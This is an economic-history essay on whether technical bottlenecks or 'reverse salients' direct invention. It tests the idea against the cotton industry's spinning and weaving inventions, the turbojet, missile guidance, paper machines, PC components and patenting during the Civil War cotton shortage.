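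Mowery and Rosenberg concluded in 1979 that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient. This claim is compatible with Rosenberg's 1969 paper, in which visible problems in the workshop set engineers to work, although the two seem to conflict. In 1969 Rosenberg said he was mainly concerned with how demand for new techniques arises and how people perceive it, not with how well an economy can supply them. In a footnote he wrote that the critical question was why some economies had responded creatively to such demand and others had not. A workshop problem such as a slow drill is also much more specific than "market demand". However, the 1969 paper does not meet the standards of the 1979 paper, because it too relies on successes and defines its inducements broadly.

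The best answer to Mokyr is Rosenberg's claim that industrial countries solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve. If he is right, inventors have many solvable problems to choose from at any date, and something other than existing knowledge must determine which ones they take up. If most unmet needs instead lie beyond existing knowledge, then when each problem became solvable explains most of the history. Rosenberg did not count the solvable problems that people ignored, and doing so would be hard because problems nobody tried to solve leave few records. Mokyr and others have made the same objection about cotton in particular.

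Even a well-defined need does not explain how an inventor gets the idea. *The structure of invention* makes this criticism of Jacob Schmookler, the economist who argued in the 1960s that demand largely governs invention. The central step in Schmookler's account is when somebody creates or recognises the "root idea", but he does not explain how people arrive at one. For example, the need for better warning of air raids was clear in the 1930s, but nothing about that need pointed to radio waves.

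### Naming the bottleneck afterwards

Rosenberg's account of guns and armour shows how easily a historian can make the pattern fit. In the 1850s Joseph Whitworth and William Armstrong developed powerful rifled guns, and navies responded by armouring their ships. Thicker plate then required bigger guns. By 1881 HMS *Inflexible* had armour 24 inches thick in places, and Britain had been building 80-ton guns since the 1870s. Rosenberg calls this a classic case of one improvement leading to another. But he treats the armourers' defeat by firearms as a complete triumph for one side. If the theory allows the lagging side either to catch up or to fail, neither outcome can test it.

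The charge of circularity is most serious when a historian uses the invention to identify the bottleneck. If bicycle makers adopted a faster drill, the historian concludes that drilling was the bottleneck. If they had instead adopted a hub that needed no drilling, the historian would have concluded that the bottleneck was the design of the hub. On this reasoning every successful invention removes a bottleneck, so no historical evidence could count against the claim that bottlenecks direct invention.

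Hindsight also affects which part seems to have lagged. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, argued that a technology usually looks like the natural next step once it has succeeded. It may be the best because people adopted it early, for whatever reason, and then spent money and effort improving it while its rivals stagnated. A historian who compares it with those neglected rivals will see a lag that contemporaries might not have seen. When a reading group at the DEMAND research centre discussed Hughes's *Networks of Power*, its members asked whether anyone could identify the reverse salients that engineers are fixing now. They found his account of early electricity convincing, but his main ideas less convincing when applied to the present day.

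To answer the charge, somebody has to identify the lagging part from evidence that does not include the later invention. This would require:

- A stated goal for the system, such as finished hubs per hour, and a fixed boundary around it.
- A list of all the parts at one level of description, so that nobody can rename the vacuum tube an "electronic switch" once the transistor appears.
- An estimate of how much the whole would gain if each part alone improved, based on such things as capacity, idle time and breakdowns.
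- Dated records of what people worked on, including the projects that failed.
- A statement in advance of what result would count against the theory.

The analyst must also allow for luck. Rosenberg divided a machine tool into four parts, so engineers who picked one at random would work on the lagging part a quarter of the time. Suppose a historian identified the lagging part in ten separate cases and found that engineers had turned to it next in six. Random choice would produce six or more such cases only about 2 per cent of the time, so this would be fairly strong evidence. It would be very weak evidence if the historian had picked the six successes from an unknown number of cases.

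The cases of high-speed steel and copper mains could pass such a test, because engineers could measure or calculate the limit beforehand. The criticism therefore defeats many of the stories about bottlenecks, but not the idea itself. Economists have since devised numerical measures of lag.

A prediction made in advance can bring about what it predicts. MacKenzie's example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on the most advanced microchips. He describes it as a belief that became self-fulfilling because it guided the industry's technical and investment decisions. Similarly, if respected engineers announce that one part is the bottleneck, others may work on it because of the announcement. A fair test therefore has to measure the lag in the equipment and record what people believed about it.

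### Whose goal makes a part lag?

MacKenzie's earlier study of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), is the best-known challenge to the idea that engineers can simply see which part of a technology is lagging. An inertial guidance system tracks a missile's position without outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes in the missile's speed, and gyroscopes provide a fixed directional reference. Gyroscopes drift slightly, which is enough to make the missile miss.

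Suppose gyroscope drift alone would cause a typical miss of 1,200 metres and all other errors together a miss of 900. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 1,500 metres. Halving the gyroscope error reduces this to about 1,080 metres, while halving all the other errors reduces it only to about 1,280. Anyone who wants to destroy a missile in a hardened silo, which requires a near hit, will say that the gyroscopes lag. But a miss of 1,500 metres hardly matters to someone who wants to threaten a large city. For that purpose, the lagging part may be the missile's range or its submarine's ability to stay hidden.

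American planners disagreed about the goal. The Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, mainly to survive an attack and retaliate against cities, while many in the Air Force wanted weapons that could hit Soviet forces. MacKenzie argued that ever greater accuracy resulted from conflict and cooperation among the services, laboratories and politicians, and was not the natural course of missile technology. In his account, the specialists who could build better gyroscopes also helped create the demand for them. Hughes describes the reverse order, in which a system builder starts with a goal and then finds the part that stands in its way.

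People who agree on a goal may still mean different things by it. MacKenzie notes that all supercomputer buyers wanted fast machines, but that weapons laboratories, codebreakers and weather bureaus differed over what "fast" meant. For instance, a machine that does arithmetic quickly but fetches data slowly will seem well balanced to a customer who does long calculations on a few numbers, and badly unbalanced to one who searches through a great many numbers.

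The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a similar argument about bicycles. They began with "relevant social groups", whose members attach the same meaning to an object. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who disliked cycling. The athletic riders wanted speed and treated cycling as a sport, so they and the women cyclists could see different faults in the same machine.

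Later the air-filled tyre divided opinion in the same way. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, university lecture notes on Pinch and Bijker's work, some people saw the tyre as a cure for the vibration of low-wheeled bicycles, which other designers had tried to reduce with springs. Others saw it as a way to go faster, and a third group saw it as an ugly addition that made the bicycle slip sideways. Pinch and Bijker argued that racing cyclists accepted the tyre after it began to win races, although its inventor had meant it to reduce vibration. The groups would therefore have disagreed about which problem the tyre solved.

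This approach is also circular. The analyst identifies groups by finding people who talk about an object in the same way, then uses those groups to explain why people saw the object as they did. If an analyst can always find a group that wanted whatever was invented, identifying a "relevant social group" explains no more than identifying a "bottleneck" does. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, criticised the approach for concentrating on the choices of groups and neglecting the wider structure of society. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a reply to Pinch and Bijker based on a later kind of bicycle, also argued that they had said too little about the groups on which their explanation depends.

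Rosenberg and Hughes can accept most of this criticism. Once somebody states a goal, which part holds it back is a question of fact, as the missile arithmetic shows. Two admirals with different goals may name different parts and both be right. Why one goal won needs a separate explanation, which Hughes at least allowed for by including politics and organisations in his systems. But accepting the criticism limits their account, because nobody can predict the direction of invention from the machinery alone when the goal is in dispute.

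### Limits that had not arrived

In the cases Rosenberg and Hughes describe, somebody usually meets a problem before looking for an answer. The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the jet engine began instead with a "presumptive anomaly", his term for a situation in which a technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a radically different design would do much better.

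The limit in question was the propeller. Aerodynamic theory in the 1920s suggested that well-streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than existing ones, but also that propellers would work badly at such speeds. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft while it turns, so its speed through the air is:

Tip speed = √(v² + (πnD)²)

Here v is the speed of the aircraft, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. The table applies this to a 3-metre propeller that turns 25 times a second.

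| Aircraft speed | Tip speed | Share of the speed of sound at sea level | Share of the speed of sound at 10,000 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mph | 245 m/s | 72% | 82% |
| 350 mph | 283 m/s | 83% | 94% |
| 500 mph | 325 m/s | 96% | 108% |

As propeller blades approach the speed of sound, the air around them compresses and drag rises sharply, so the engine wastes more of its power. A slower propeller or thinner blades can postpone the problem, but it returns as the aircraft flies faster, because the aircraft's forward speed adds to the blades' speed through the air.

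In 1928 Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis about flight at 500 miles an hour, when the force's fighters could reach about 150. He applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. Hans von Ohain began work independently in Germany a few years later, and his engine powered the first jet aircraft in August 1939. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of early jet propulsion, the fastest aircraft were running into compressibility effects on their wings and propellers at about that time. Whittle had therefore been working on the turbojet for nearly ten years before pilots encountered these effects.

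Constant's case counts against the claim that inventors respond to imbalances they meet in their daily work. It counts much less against the wider claim that technical limits guide invention, because Whittle did respond to a limit, though he learned of it from theory rather than from a failure. Dahmén's entrepreneurs acted similarly when they supplied missing parts before the gaps held anything up. The turbojet is also a good answer to the charge of circularity, since engineers identified the lagging part in advance and gave reasons that others could check. But they could do so only because aerodynamics had advanced, so in this case new knowledge both revealed the need and helped to meet it.

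Theory was a poorer guide to whether the alternative would work. Rosenberg recounts that in 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft quite impractical. It calculated that such an engine would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed slightly over one pound. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

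### Inventions that nobody had asked for

Other inventions answered no recognised need. Einstein had worked out the physics of the laser by 1916, and engineers built one about 45 years later. The patent department at Bell, the American telephone company, at first refused to patent it, arguing that light waves had never been important to communications. Rosenberg emphasises that the laser came out of pure research and was not an obvious substitute for anything existing. Yet by 1988 a single optical cable across the Atlantic, which depended on lasers, could carry 40,000 conversations, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. The need for more transatlantic capacity did not lead anyone to the laser, though it might explain the cable.

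Inventors also often meet one need and discover later that they have met others. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and now use them for more than twenty disorders. Guglielmo Marconi expected ships, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages, and did not think of broadcasting. A historian who assumes that inventors were looking for the uses their inventions have today will attribute some inventions to needs that did not prompt them.

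Rosenberg deliberately chose these examples from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, so they probably make invention look more surprising than it usually is. In the same essay he reports surveys in which American companies spent around 80 per cent of their research and development money on improving existing products. Lagging parts could direct much of that work even if they had nothing to do with the origin of the laser. However, a few unplanned inventions may account for a good deal of the benefit, since benefit need not be proportional to spending. An unplanned invention can also create a lag. The laser was of little use to telephone companies without optical fibre, so once it existed, anyone who wanted to send calls by light had a definite problem to work on.

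### Questions that evidence can answer

Some of this dispute is about words, since nobody can prove that the limit on propellers was a need rather than an opportunity. But the critics and their opponents also disagree about facts.

Rosenberg and Hughes expect inventive effort to go to the lagging part, and price theorists expect the same when the parts are hard to substitute for one another. MacKenzie would expect effort to follow the goals of whoever pays for the work. Patents and company records can show where people worked, and so whether effort followed the lag, provided that the lag is not measured from the same patents.

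Mokyr's argument implies that effort to fix a lagging part achieves little until the necessary knowledge exists, however badly people want the result. Long-unsolved problems are the best evidence on this. Lagging parts may determine where engineers look for improvements, but how soon they find any may depend on the state of knowledge.

Engineers have identified the lagging part in advance at least once, with the turbojet, but one famous success could be luck. A convincing test of whether they can do so reliably would need many dated predictions, including those that named the wrong part.

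## Did spinning and weaving take turns as the bottleneck?

The standard example of lagging parts directing invention comes from the British cotton industry. In the usual story, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 made weavers so fast that they ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton responded with machines that made yarn plentiful. Weavers then became scarce, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom. Rosenberg covered the sequence in one sentence in 1969, remarking that it was practically obligatory in any account of the industry. If the story were true, it would be good evidence, because inventors would have turned to the lagging part twice in a row. Enough records survive to check the dates and quantities.

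Cloth is made of lengthwise threads, the warp, and a crosswise thread, the weft, which a shuttle carries between them. Kay's device let the weaver send the shuttle across the loom by jerking a cord instead of throwing it by hand. To make yarn, a spinner draws out a loose strand of cotton, a roving, and twists it. On a hand wheel, she controlled how the strand drew out with her fingers and made one thread at a time.

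Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from about 1766, gripped several rovings in a wooden clasp so that one person could stretch and twist them all at once. Its yarn was soft and suitable only for weft. Arkwright's water frame, from the end of the 1760s, drew out the cotton between rollers and made a harder yarn for warp. Crompton's mule, from about 1779, combined rollers with a moving carriage and could spin either kind, including very fine yarn. Cartwright's loom mechanized the movements of weaving.

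### How much labour yarn required

*Spinning jenny*, an encyclopedia article, says that it took up to three hand spinners to keep one weaver in yarn. Somebody also had to card the raw cotton, which means combing it with wire teeth, and form it into rovings. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence from the mid-eighteenth century that one woman could do this for three spinners. The four women would together have cost more than the weaver even if each earned only a third of his wage. So spinning was probably the larger labour cost before anybody used a flying shuttle, and an inventor who simply wanted to save labour already had a reason to start there.

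A trade that needs three spinners for every weaver is in balance as long as it has them, so a high ratio of spinners to weavers is not in itself an imbalance. Lancashire's "cottons" also contained linen, usually as the warp, and most of the linen yarn came already spun from Ireland and the Baltic. Local women therefore had to spin only half the yarn or less.

Maw and colleagues estimated how much yarn a worker could spin in a day, in hanks of 840 yards. The last column of the table assumes that a hand weaver used 24 hanks a day, the output of three hand spinners. The column leaves out preparation and ignores differences in the fineness of the yarn, so it is only a rough guide.

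| Machine | Spindles per machine | Hanks per worker per day | Workers needed to supply one hand weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Jenny, 1770s | 16 | 26 | 0.94 |
| Water frame, 1770s | 48 | 51 | 0.47 |
| Mule, 1770s | 48 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Jenny, 1790s | 93 | 74 | 0.32 |
| Mule, 1790s | 169 | 141 | 0.17 |
| Mule, early 1830s | 298 | 828 | 0.03 |

The early jenny had sixteen spindles but only tripled a spinner's output, because each spindle made a fifth as much yarn as a hand wheel. The machine was clumsier than fingers, and the operator often had to stop to mend broken threads. If a flying shuttle had doubled a weaver's speed, he would have needed yarn from six hand spinners or about two early jennies. By the early 1830s, one worker on power-assisted mules could have supplied about 35 weavers working at the old speed.

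At first, the gains were smaller for the whole job of turning raw cotton into yarn. Based on annual figures from Maw and colleagues, a pound of yarn took about 2.7 days of work by hand, including preparation, and about 1.3 days with an early jenny. By 1817 it took a little over a quarter of a day, and by 1850 about an hour.

The jenny tripled the spinner's output but only doubled output per worker, because carding and roving had not sped up. A Barcelona workshop in 1786 needed five people preparing cotton for every four at its jennies, compared with one for every three hand spinners. Lancashire workshops added carding machines and large jennies for making rovings, and by 1779 rioters were destroying preparatory machines as well as spinning ones. This sequence fits Rosenberg's account much better than the famous alternation between spinning and weaving does. Preparation and spinning often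 took place under one roof, the same employer paid for both, and the response came within about a dozen years.

### Did the flying shuttle make yarn scarce?

O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, in *Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, rejected the first step in the usual story, arguing that Kay's shuttle had too limited an effect to account for the wave of spinning inventions in the third quarter of the century. Kay himself explained to the Society of Arts, a London body that encouraged inventions, that the shuttle did little for narrow cloth. Most Lancashire cottons were less than a yard and a quarter wide, and cotton weavers there made little use of the shuttle before Hargreaves built his jenny.

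The search for a spinning machine also began long before the shuttle could have caused a yarn shortage in cotton. Lewis Paul, who worked with John Wyatt, patented a roller-spinning machine in 1738, only five years after Kay's patent. Arkwright later succeeded with the same principle. The usual story doesn't explain Kay's own invention either, since no glut of yarn came before it.

Wool also fits the story poorly. Weavers of broad woollen cloth had more to gain from the shuttle than cotton weavers did, so the shortage of yarn should have been worse in their trade. Yet according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, wool spinners generally kept the hand wheel long after the jenny had succeeded in cotton. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the shuttle had prompted the jenny, though it isn't conclusive, because the two trades used different fibres and were organised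 differently.

### High wages or a local shortage?

Yarn could still have been scarce for some other reason. On the price view, the scarcity would show in spinners' wages. Allen (2009), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argued that British wages were so high relative to the cost of equipment that the jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India. It was therefore worth the expense of developing one only in Britain. Allen later calculated that spinning machinery had become much more profitable in the late seventeenth century, which helps to explain why nobody mechanised sooner. But the jenny came more than sixty years after that change, so his argument explains why it was invented in the eighteenth century better than why it was invented in the 1760s.

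Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, assembled records of hand spinners' earnings and found low wages with no substantial rise before the jenny. The dispute is partly about how much a woman could spin in a day. If a manufacturer paid 12 pence per pound of yarn, a spinner who made a pound a day, as Allen assumes, would earn 12 pence a day, while one who made 0.417 pounds, the figure Humphries and Schneider prefer for cotton, would earn 5. Maw and colleagues put daily output at half a pound for yarn of average fineness. Allen objected that his critics had relied on data from part-time and low-quality workers. Humphries and Schneider replied, in *Response to Allen*, that a larger set of records confirmed their findings.

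O'Brien and colleagues add that new textile machines spread faster in Lancashire and Yorkshire, where wages had traditionally been low, than in Wiltshire and East Anglia. That counts against the simple explanation that high wages drove mechanization, though success could also raise a region's wages. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that wages in the Yorkshire cloth trade were comparatively high by about 1800.

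Styles, in *Fashion, Textiles and the Origins of Industrial Revolution*, complained that historians had dismissed hand spinning as a low-skill "bottleneck" and paid too little attention to yarns, fabrics and markets. Those details matter a good deal in Hargreaves's case. He was a weaver near Blackburn, where the main product was a plain cloth, half linen warp and half cotton weft, for London's printing works. From about 1750, manufacturers gave each weaver a ready-spun warp and a parcel of raw cotton, and left him to get the cotton spun. Meanwhile, the booming worsted industry, which made cloth from long-fibred wool, offered local women attractive wages to spin for it instead.

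Hargreaves probably worked under this arrangement. His first jenny had eight spindles and suited children, because the clasp replaced the spinner's skilled fingers. A weaver who owned one could get his weft from his own household.

Other Lancashire manufacturers could avoid the problem by using more linen yarn, which cost about half as much as cotton yarn. The merchant Samuel Touchet said in 1750 that the high price of cotton had forced makers of some fabrics to do this. Makers of the Blackburn cloth could not, because linen takes dye badly and more of it would have spoiled the printed pattern. Linen yarn was therefore a good substitute for cotton yarn in striped and checked cloth but a poor one in cloth for printing, and the jenny came from the district that specialised in cloth for printing.

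This is close to what Rosenberg meant by a focusing device. The weaver who ran short of yarn also had the skill to work on the problem. His family's spinning had no separate price, since the manufacturer paid one sum for the finished cloth. But piece rates for spinning in Lancashire had also risen, by perhaps as much as half in the century before 1770, so local prices would explain the invention nearly as well. The worsted and sailcloth industries of northern England faced some of the same pressures without producing a comparable machine.

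The French evidence is ambiguous in a similar way. Of forty jennies that went to the town of Noyon in the 1780s to spin coarse yarn, only six were still in use in 1789. Cheap labour could explain this, as Allen would expect. So could the type of cotton, because French spinners often used short, brittle fibres from the eastern Mediterranean, which worked badly on the jenny.

Some people wanted spinning machines to provide work for spare labour, not to make up for a shortage of spinners. The Society of Arts, which offered prizes for such machines, was preoccupied with replacing imports and finding work for under-employed women and children, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Several inventors of the 1760s designed multi-spindle machines, mainly for linen yarn, so that very young pauper children could work them.

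### What the patents show

If inventors had alternated between spinning and weaving, their patents should have clustered first in one and then in the other. O'Brien and colleagues found no such clustering at particular stages of production in the eighteenth-century records, and they found that textile inventors before about 1760 had mostly devised new kinds of cloth. In *Inventive Activity in the British Textile Industry, 1700–1800* (1992), the same three historians dated the main break in the nature of textile invention to the 1790s and connected it with a shift towards saving labour and other inputs. Patentees' stated aims are imperfect evidence, though, because crowds sometimes attacked machines that threatened their work, which gave inventors a reason not to advertise how many workers they would replace.

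Simple patent counts are even less informative. The number of textile patents rose from 34 in 1725–49 to 236 in 1775–99 and 1,509 in 1825–49, but patents overall grew just as quickly, and the textile share was about 19 per cent in all three periods. A count also gives the jenny the same weight as a patent from the same year for hosiery for people with rheumatism and gout. Sullivan (1995), in *Patent Counts and Textile Invention*, defended using such data and pointed to an acceleration he had found in individual industries. The three historians replied in *There Is Nothing Outside the Text* by distinguishing innovative activity from the resulting inventions. Patent counts measure both poorly, because many inventors never applied for a patent. A sharper test is possible for the 1860s, when war cut off American cotton, because the timing of that shortage is undisputed.

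O'Brien and colleagues found more useful evidence in the histories of some 2,500 people involved in textile invention. Before about 1790, inventors often came from other occupations and from places far from the industry. Most later inventors worked in textiles and made modest improvements to solve well-defined problems. Rosenberg's account of engineers who meet a problem in their daily work therefore fits the improvement of the famous machines better than their invention.

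### The shortage of weavers

Cartwright was one of the outsiders, an Anglican clergyman who had never studied a loom. By his later account, he took up the problem in 1784 after hearing Manchester men say that mills would soon spin more cotton than anyone could find workers to weave. This is the best support for the usual story because it ties a specific machine to a specific imbalance, which was largely still to come.

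*The Industrial Revolution* relates that Cartwright's first loom needed two strong men to keep it going even slowly, and that he went to watch a weaver at work only after patenting it. His mill at Doncaster failed, and another firm's attempt at Manchester in 1790 disappointed its owners. Power looms became profitable at Glasgow in 1801.

Weaving had its own lagging step. Warp threads need a coat of paste, called size, to survive the strain of weaving. When workers brushed it on by hand, they had to keep stopping the loom, so a power loom was scarcely worth having. In the early nineteenth century inventors devised machines that sized the warp beforehand, and one weaver could then mind two looms.

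An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook reports about 2,000 power looms around Manchester in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821, with at least 10,000 in Great Britain by 1823. Estimates for 1829 range from about 50,000 to 80,000, and by 1833 there were about 100,000. Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom* gives a figure of 250,000 cotton power looms in 1850. It also quotes Richard Guest's 1823 claim that a boy or girl with two power looms could produce three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver.

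By Guest's figure, each power loom did the work of 1.75 hand weavers, so the 10,000 looms of 1823 could do the work of 17,500. Britain had close to a quarter of a million hand weavers at the peak, around 1810 to 1820. In 1823, nearly forty years after Cartwright's patent, power looms therefore added only about 7 per cent to what those weavers could make. By 1833 power looms could do the work of about 175,000 hand weavers, a capacity comparable to that of the hand weavers themselves.

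New weavers had relieved the shortage long before that. Cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers and their earnings in the late eighteenth century, and many more people took up the trade. By 1813 there were too many weavers. Some 10,000 joined a strike that year, and *The Industrial Revolution* notes that machinery could not explain their distress because the power loom was still at an early stage. The lag in weaving was a tension, in Dahmén's sense, that people could remove without inventing anything.

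Low pay then helped the handloom to survive. Allen extended his wage argument to the power loom, tracing its perfection to the wages of hand weavers relative to the cost of machinery. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer who could hire weavers for very little had less reason to buy a machine. According to reports published in 1840, an official inquirer named Hickson was surprised by how many handlooms were still weaving cotton despite the competition.

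### How long relief took

Weavers near Blackburn began using small jennies to ease their yarn shortage within a few years of the invention, although neighbours who feared cuts in piece rates were hostile at first. Estimates that Maw and colleagues collected from contemporaries suggest that the shortage took longer to ease in the industry as a whole.

| Thousands of spindles | Jenny | Mule | Water frame and its successor, the throstle |
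|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | 283 | 4 | 60 |
| 1789 | 1,400 | 700 | 310 |
| 1811 | 156 | 4,200 | 311 |
| 1845 | 0 | 13,000 | 4,500 |

The early figures are uncertain, since the 1789 estimate came from a lobbyist for the cotton manufacturers and Crompton made the 1811 count while seeking compensation for inventing the mule. Prices also suggest that yarn became plentiful in the last years of the eighteenth century. A pound of fine cotton thread cost 38 shillings in 1786 and 9½ shillings in 1800, according to *The Steam Revolution* (2021). By 1800, more than thirty years had passed since Hargreaves built his jenny and more than sixty since Paul patented his rollers. Paul had identified the part to mechanise and a workable principle, but nobody made a commercial success of it for about thirty years.

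Much of the relief of the spinning bottleneck came from later improvements to the machines. Maw and colleagues found that the first jennies, water frames and mules raised output per worker threefold to sixfold, and that improvements to the mule raised it about a further twentyfold by the early 1830s. Spinning mills were also limited by their need for water power, because nearly all the good sites near the main industrial towns were already owned. The account of spinning and weaving taking turns leaves out this limit.

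The lag in weaving prompted Cartwright's search for a power loom, although the shuttle had probably not prompted the search for spinning machines. But his loom took 16 years to become profitable and nearly 50 to rival the capacity of the hand weavers. O'Brien and colleagues credit the effective solution to Richard Roberts, who also built the self-acting mule for employers facing a strike. By then the trade had a surplus of hand weavers.

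## Does inventive effort go to the lagging part? Evidence from patents and firms

In *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) proposed a numerical measure of lag between any two parts whose performance has the same unit. They applied it to personal computers between 1996 and 2006, comparing the hardware with the games that ran on it.

### Measuring the lag

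A processor has a clock speed, in megahertz, and a game has a minimum speed that it needs from the processor. The performance gap at any date is:

Gap = speed that processors offer − speed that games require

Dedehayir and Mäkinen used 161 data points for processors and about 1,200 for games. The gap between processor speed and the speed games needed widened until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then narrowed until 2006 as new games needed faster processors. Dedehayir and Mäkinen called games the reverse salient because games trailed throughout. They made the same comparison for graphics memory, where the gap kept widening.

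The graphics result is less striking than it looks, because graphics memory tends to double from one generation to the next. Suppose games always need what the best hardware offered two generations earlier. When the best hardware has 32 megabytes, games need 8 and the gap is 24. Three generations later, the best hardware has 256 megabytes, games need 64 and the gap is 192, although games are still two generations behind.

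Anyone could have calculated these gaps at the time from published specifications, so the measure does not depend on hindsight. But games were almost certain to come out as the lagging part, because a game that needed a faster processor than anyone sold would have had no buyers. Dedehayir and Mäkinen suggest that developers deliberately held back demanding games until enough customers owned the hardware. For those developers, the lagging part was the old computer in the customer's home. The gap measures unused capacity. It does not measure how much players would gain if games used that capacity, or show where anyone directed their research.

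### Working on another firm's bottleneck

Ethiraj (2007), in *Allocation of inventive effort in complex product systems*, used product reviews in technical journals to identify the components that held back personal computers from 1981 to 1998, then tested whether inventive effort later shifted towards them. The results strongly supported such a shift. Reviewers had named the constraints before the research took place, which answers the charge of circularity.

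The firms with a strong incentive to improve the lagging component were those whose own components had spare capacity. If a new processor spends much of its time waiting for a slow disk, customers will not pay much for the extra speed, so the processor's maker has a reason to work on disks. It may do this work when the disk maker has too little reason to. Ethiraj found that the incentive was stronger for firms that had already spent more on research into their own component.

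Firms may also study other components to improve their own. *The Distribution of R&D Effort in Systemic Industries* (Ethiraj and Puranam, 2004) found that makers of computer components did more productive research on their own part if they also researched the rest of the system. A disk patent held by a processor company could therefore come from either motive. The maker of the lagging part may also have less freedom to respond. *Do product architectures affect innovation productivity in complex product ecosystems?*, a study of computer patents, found that firms have fewer profitable projects to choose from when their component has to take in more design information from other components.

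Reviews are a good record of what informed people thought was slow, but they may also have influenced research, much as belief in Moore's Law guided chipmakers. Computers are also a favourable case because their components are separate products, which makes it fairly easy to see which one is holding up the rest.

### Paper machines in boom and slump

In *Technological Change as Historical Process*, Cohen (1984) traced innovations in the American pulp and paper industry from 1915 to 1940. He found that firms responded to imbalances in their machinery with innovations that increased output. A paper machine drains wet pulp on a moving belt of wire mesh, then presses and dries the sheet. After the First World War, mills began to give each section of the machine its own electric motor. Westinghouse advertised in 1921 that this could raise the speed and production of many existing machines by 25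 to 50 per cent.

Faster machines needed other improvements. Longer wire belts helped the pulp drain, inventors found ways to transfer the moving sheet from one section to the next, and the dryers got better bearings with circulating oil. In 1942 a paper-mill engineer recalled that each increase in speed had made the sheet form less well and required further changes, but that the sheets had ended up better than they were at the old speeds. This closely resembles what Rosenberg called a compulsive sequence.

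Labour was only about 10 per cent of total costs in newsprint and book-paper mills in 1915, so it was not the obvious cost to cut. Faster machines did save labour, though, because a machine running at 800 feet a minute or more needed about as many workers as one running at 300 or 400.

Efforts to make paper machines faster slackened in the early 1930s. Demand for paper fell, publishers wanted better quality, and mills had so much spare capacity that nobody installed a new machine in the United States between 1931 and 1935. A trade journal explained that individual mills had little incentive to run their existing machines faster. Few owners therefore had a reason to improve whatever part still limited a machine's speed. This fits Hughes's view that reverse salients occur in growing systems, though the price view also predicts less invention when a market shrinks.

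Cohen also found an "evolutionary bias": firms favoured changes they could fit to the machines they already had. Those machines lasted a long time, and six from 1860 were still running in 1937. Interdependence can therefore draw effort to a lagging part while discouraging more radical designs that would bypass it. Cohen's evidence comes largely from trade journals, which probably reported successful changes more often than failed ones.

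### When American cotton stopped coming

The American Civil War is a sharper test, because British textile inventors did not cause it and did not expect it to be so large. In 1860 the United States supplied 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 per cent. The Union navy then blockaded the Southern ports, and by 1862 India's share of imports had risen to 74 per cent. British cotton output fell by as much as half.

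Indian cotton was difficult to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut the short Indian fibres. Middlemen also added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, therefore identified three kinds of machine as the bottleneck:

- gins, which separate the fibre from the seeds
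- openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the compressed cotton
- the parts of carding machines that remove dirt.

The British Patent Office sorted patents by type of machine, so Hanlon could compare these three groups with 19 other groups of preparation and spinning technology between 1855 and 1876. He dated each patent by its application, so delays in granting patents do not affect the timing. Before the war, the three groups made up 4 to 6 per cent of the patents in the comparison. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6 per cent by 1867. Allowing for changes in the other groups, the war roughly tripled the number of patents for these machines.

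Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon also counted those whose owners paid a substantial fee after three years to keep them in force. Fewer than one in five patents were renewed this way. Renewed patents in three groups of machines rose nearly fourfold relative to the other groups, but the statistics are fragile because only three groups were affected. The increase in all patents passes even Hanlon's most cautious test, while the increase in renewed patents does not.

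Hanlon had read hundreds of patent abstracts before settling on his three groups, so hindsight may have influenced his choice. But Indian cotton's faults were well known, and other records suggest that the machines changed too. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer of textile machinery, had made no gins before the war and went through four designs in about four years. It also received 53 orders to alter a total of at least 1,085 carding machines.

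Hanlon estimated that spinning mills wasted 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent in 1866–68. Waste of other cotton, mostly American, stayed at about 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that the switch to Indian cotton caused all the extra waste in 1862. Some of the later improvement may have come from workers' growing experience.

Inventors helped mills use Indian cotton, which had become relatively plentiful, rather than use scarce American cotton more efficiently. Within that task, they worked on the steps that gave the most trouble. The theory of directed technical change predicts that inventors would focus on Indian cotton if the two kinds were fairly good substitutes, but Rosenberg better explains why they worked on cleaning it rather than on weaving, where patents did not increase.

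Prices moved as the theory predicts when inputs are easy enough to substitute for each other. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to comparable American cotton, as expected when its relative supply rose. Its relative price began to recover in October 1862, reached its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed there or higher until 1874, although Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but they supplied too little of the market to attract many new machines, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. This comparison makes it more likely that the new machines raised demand for Indian cotton.

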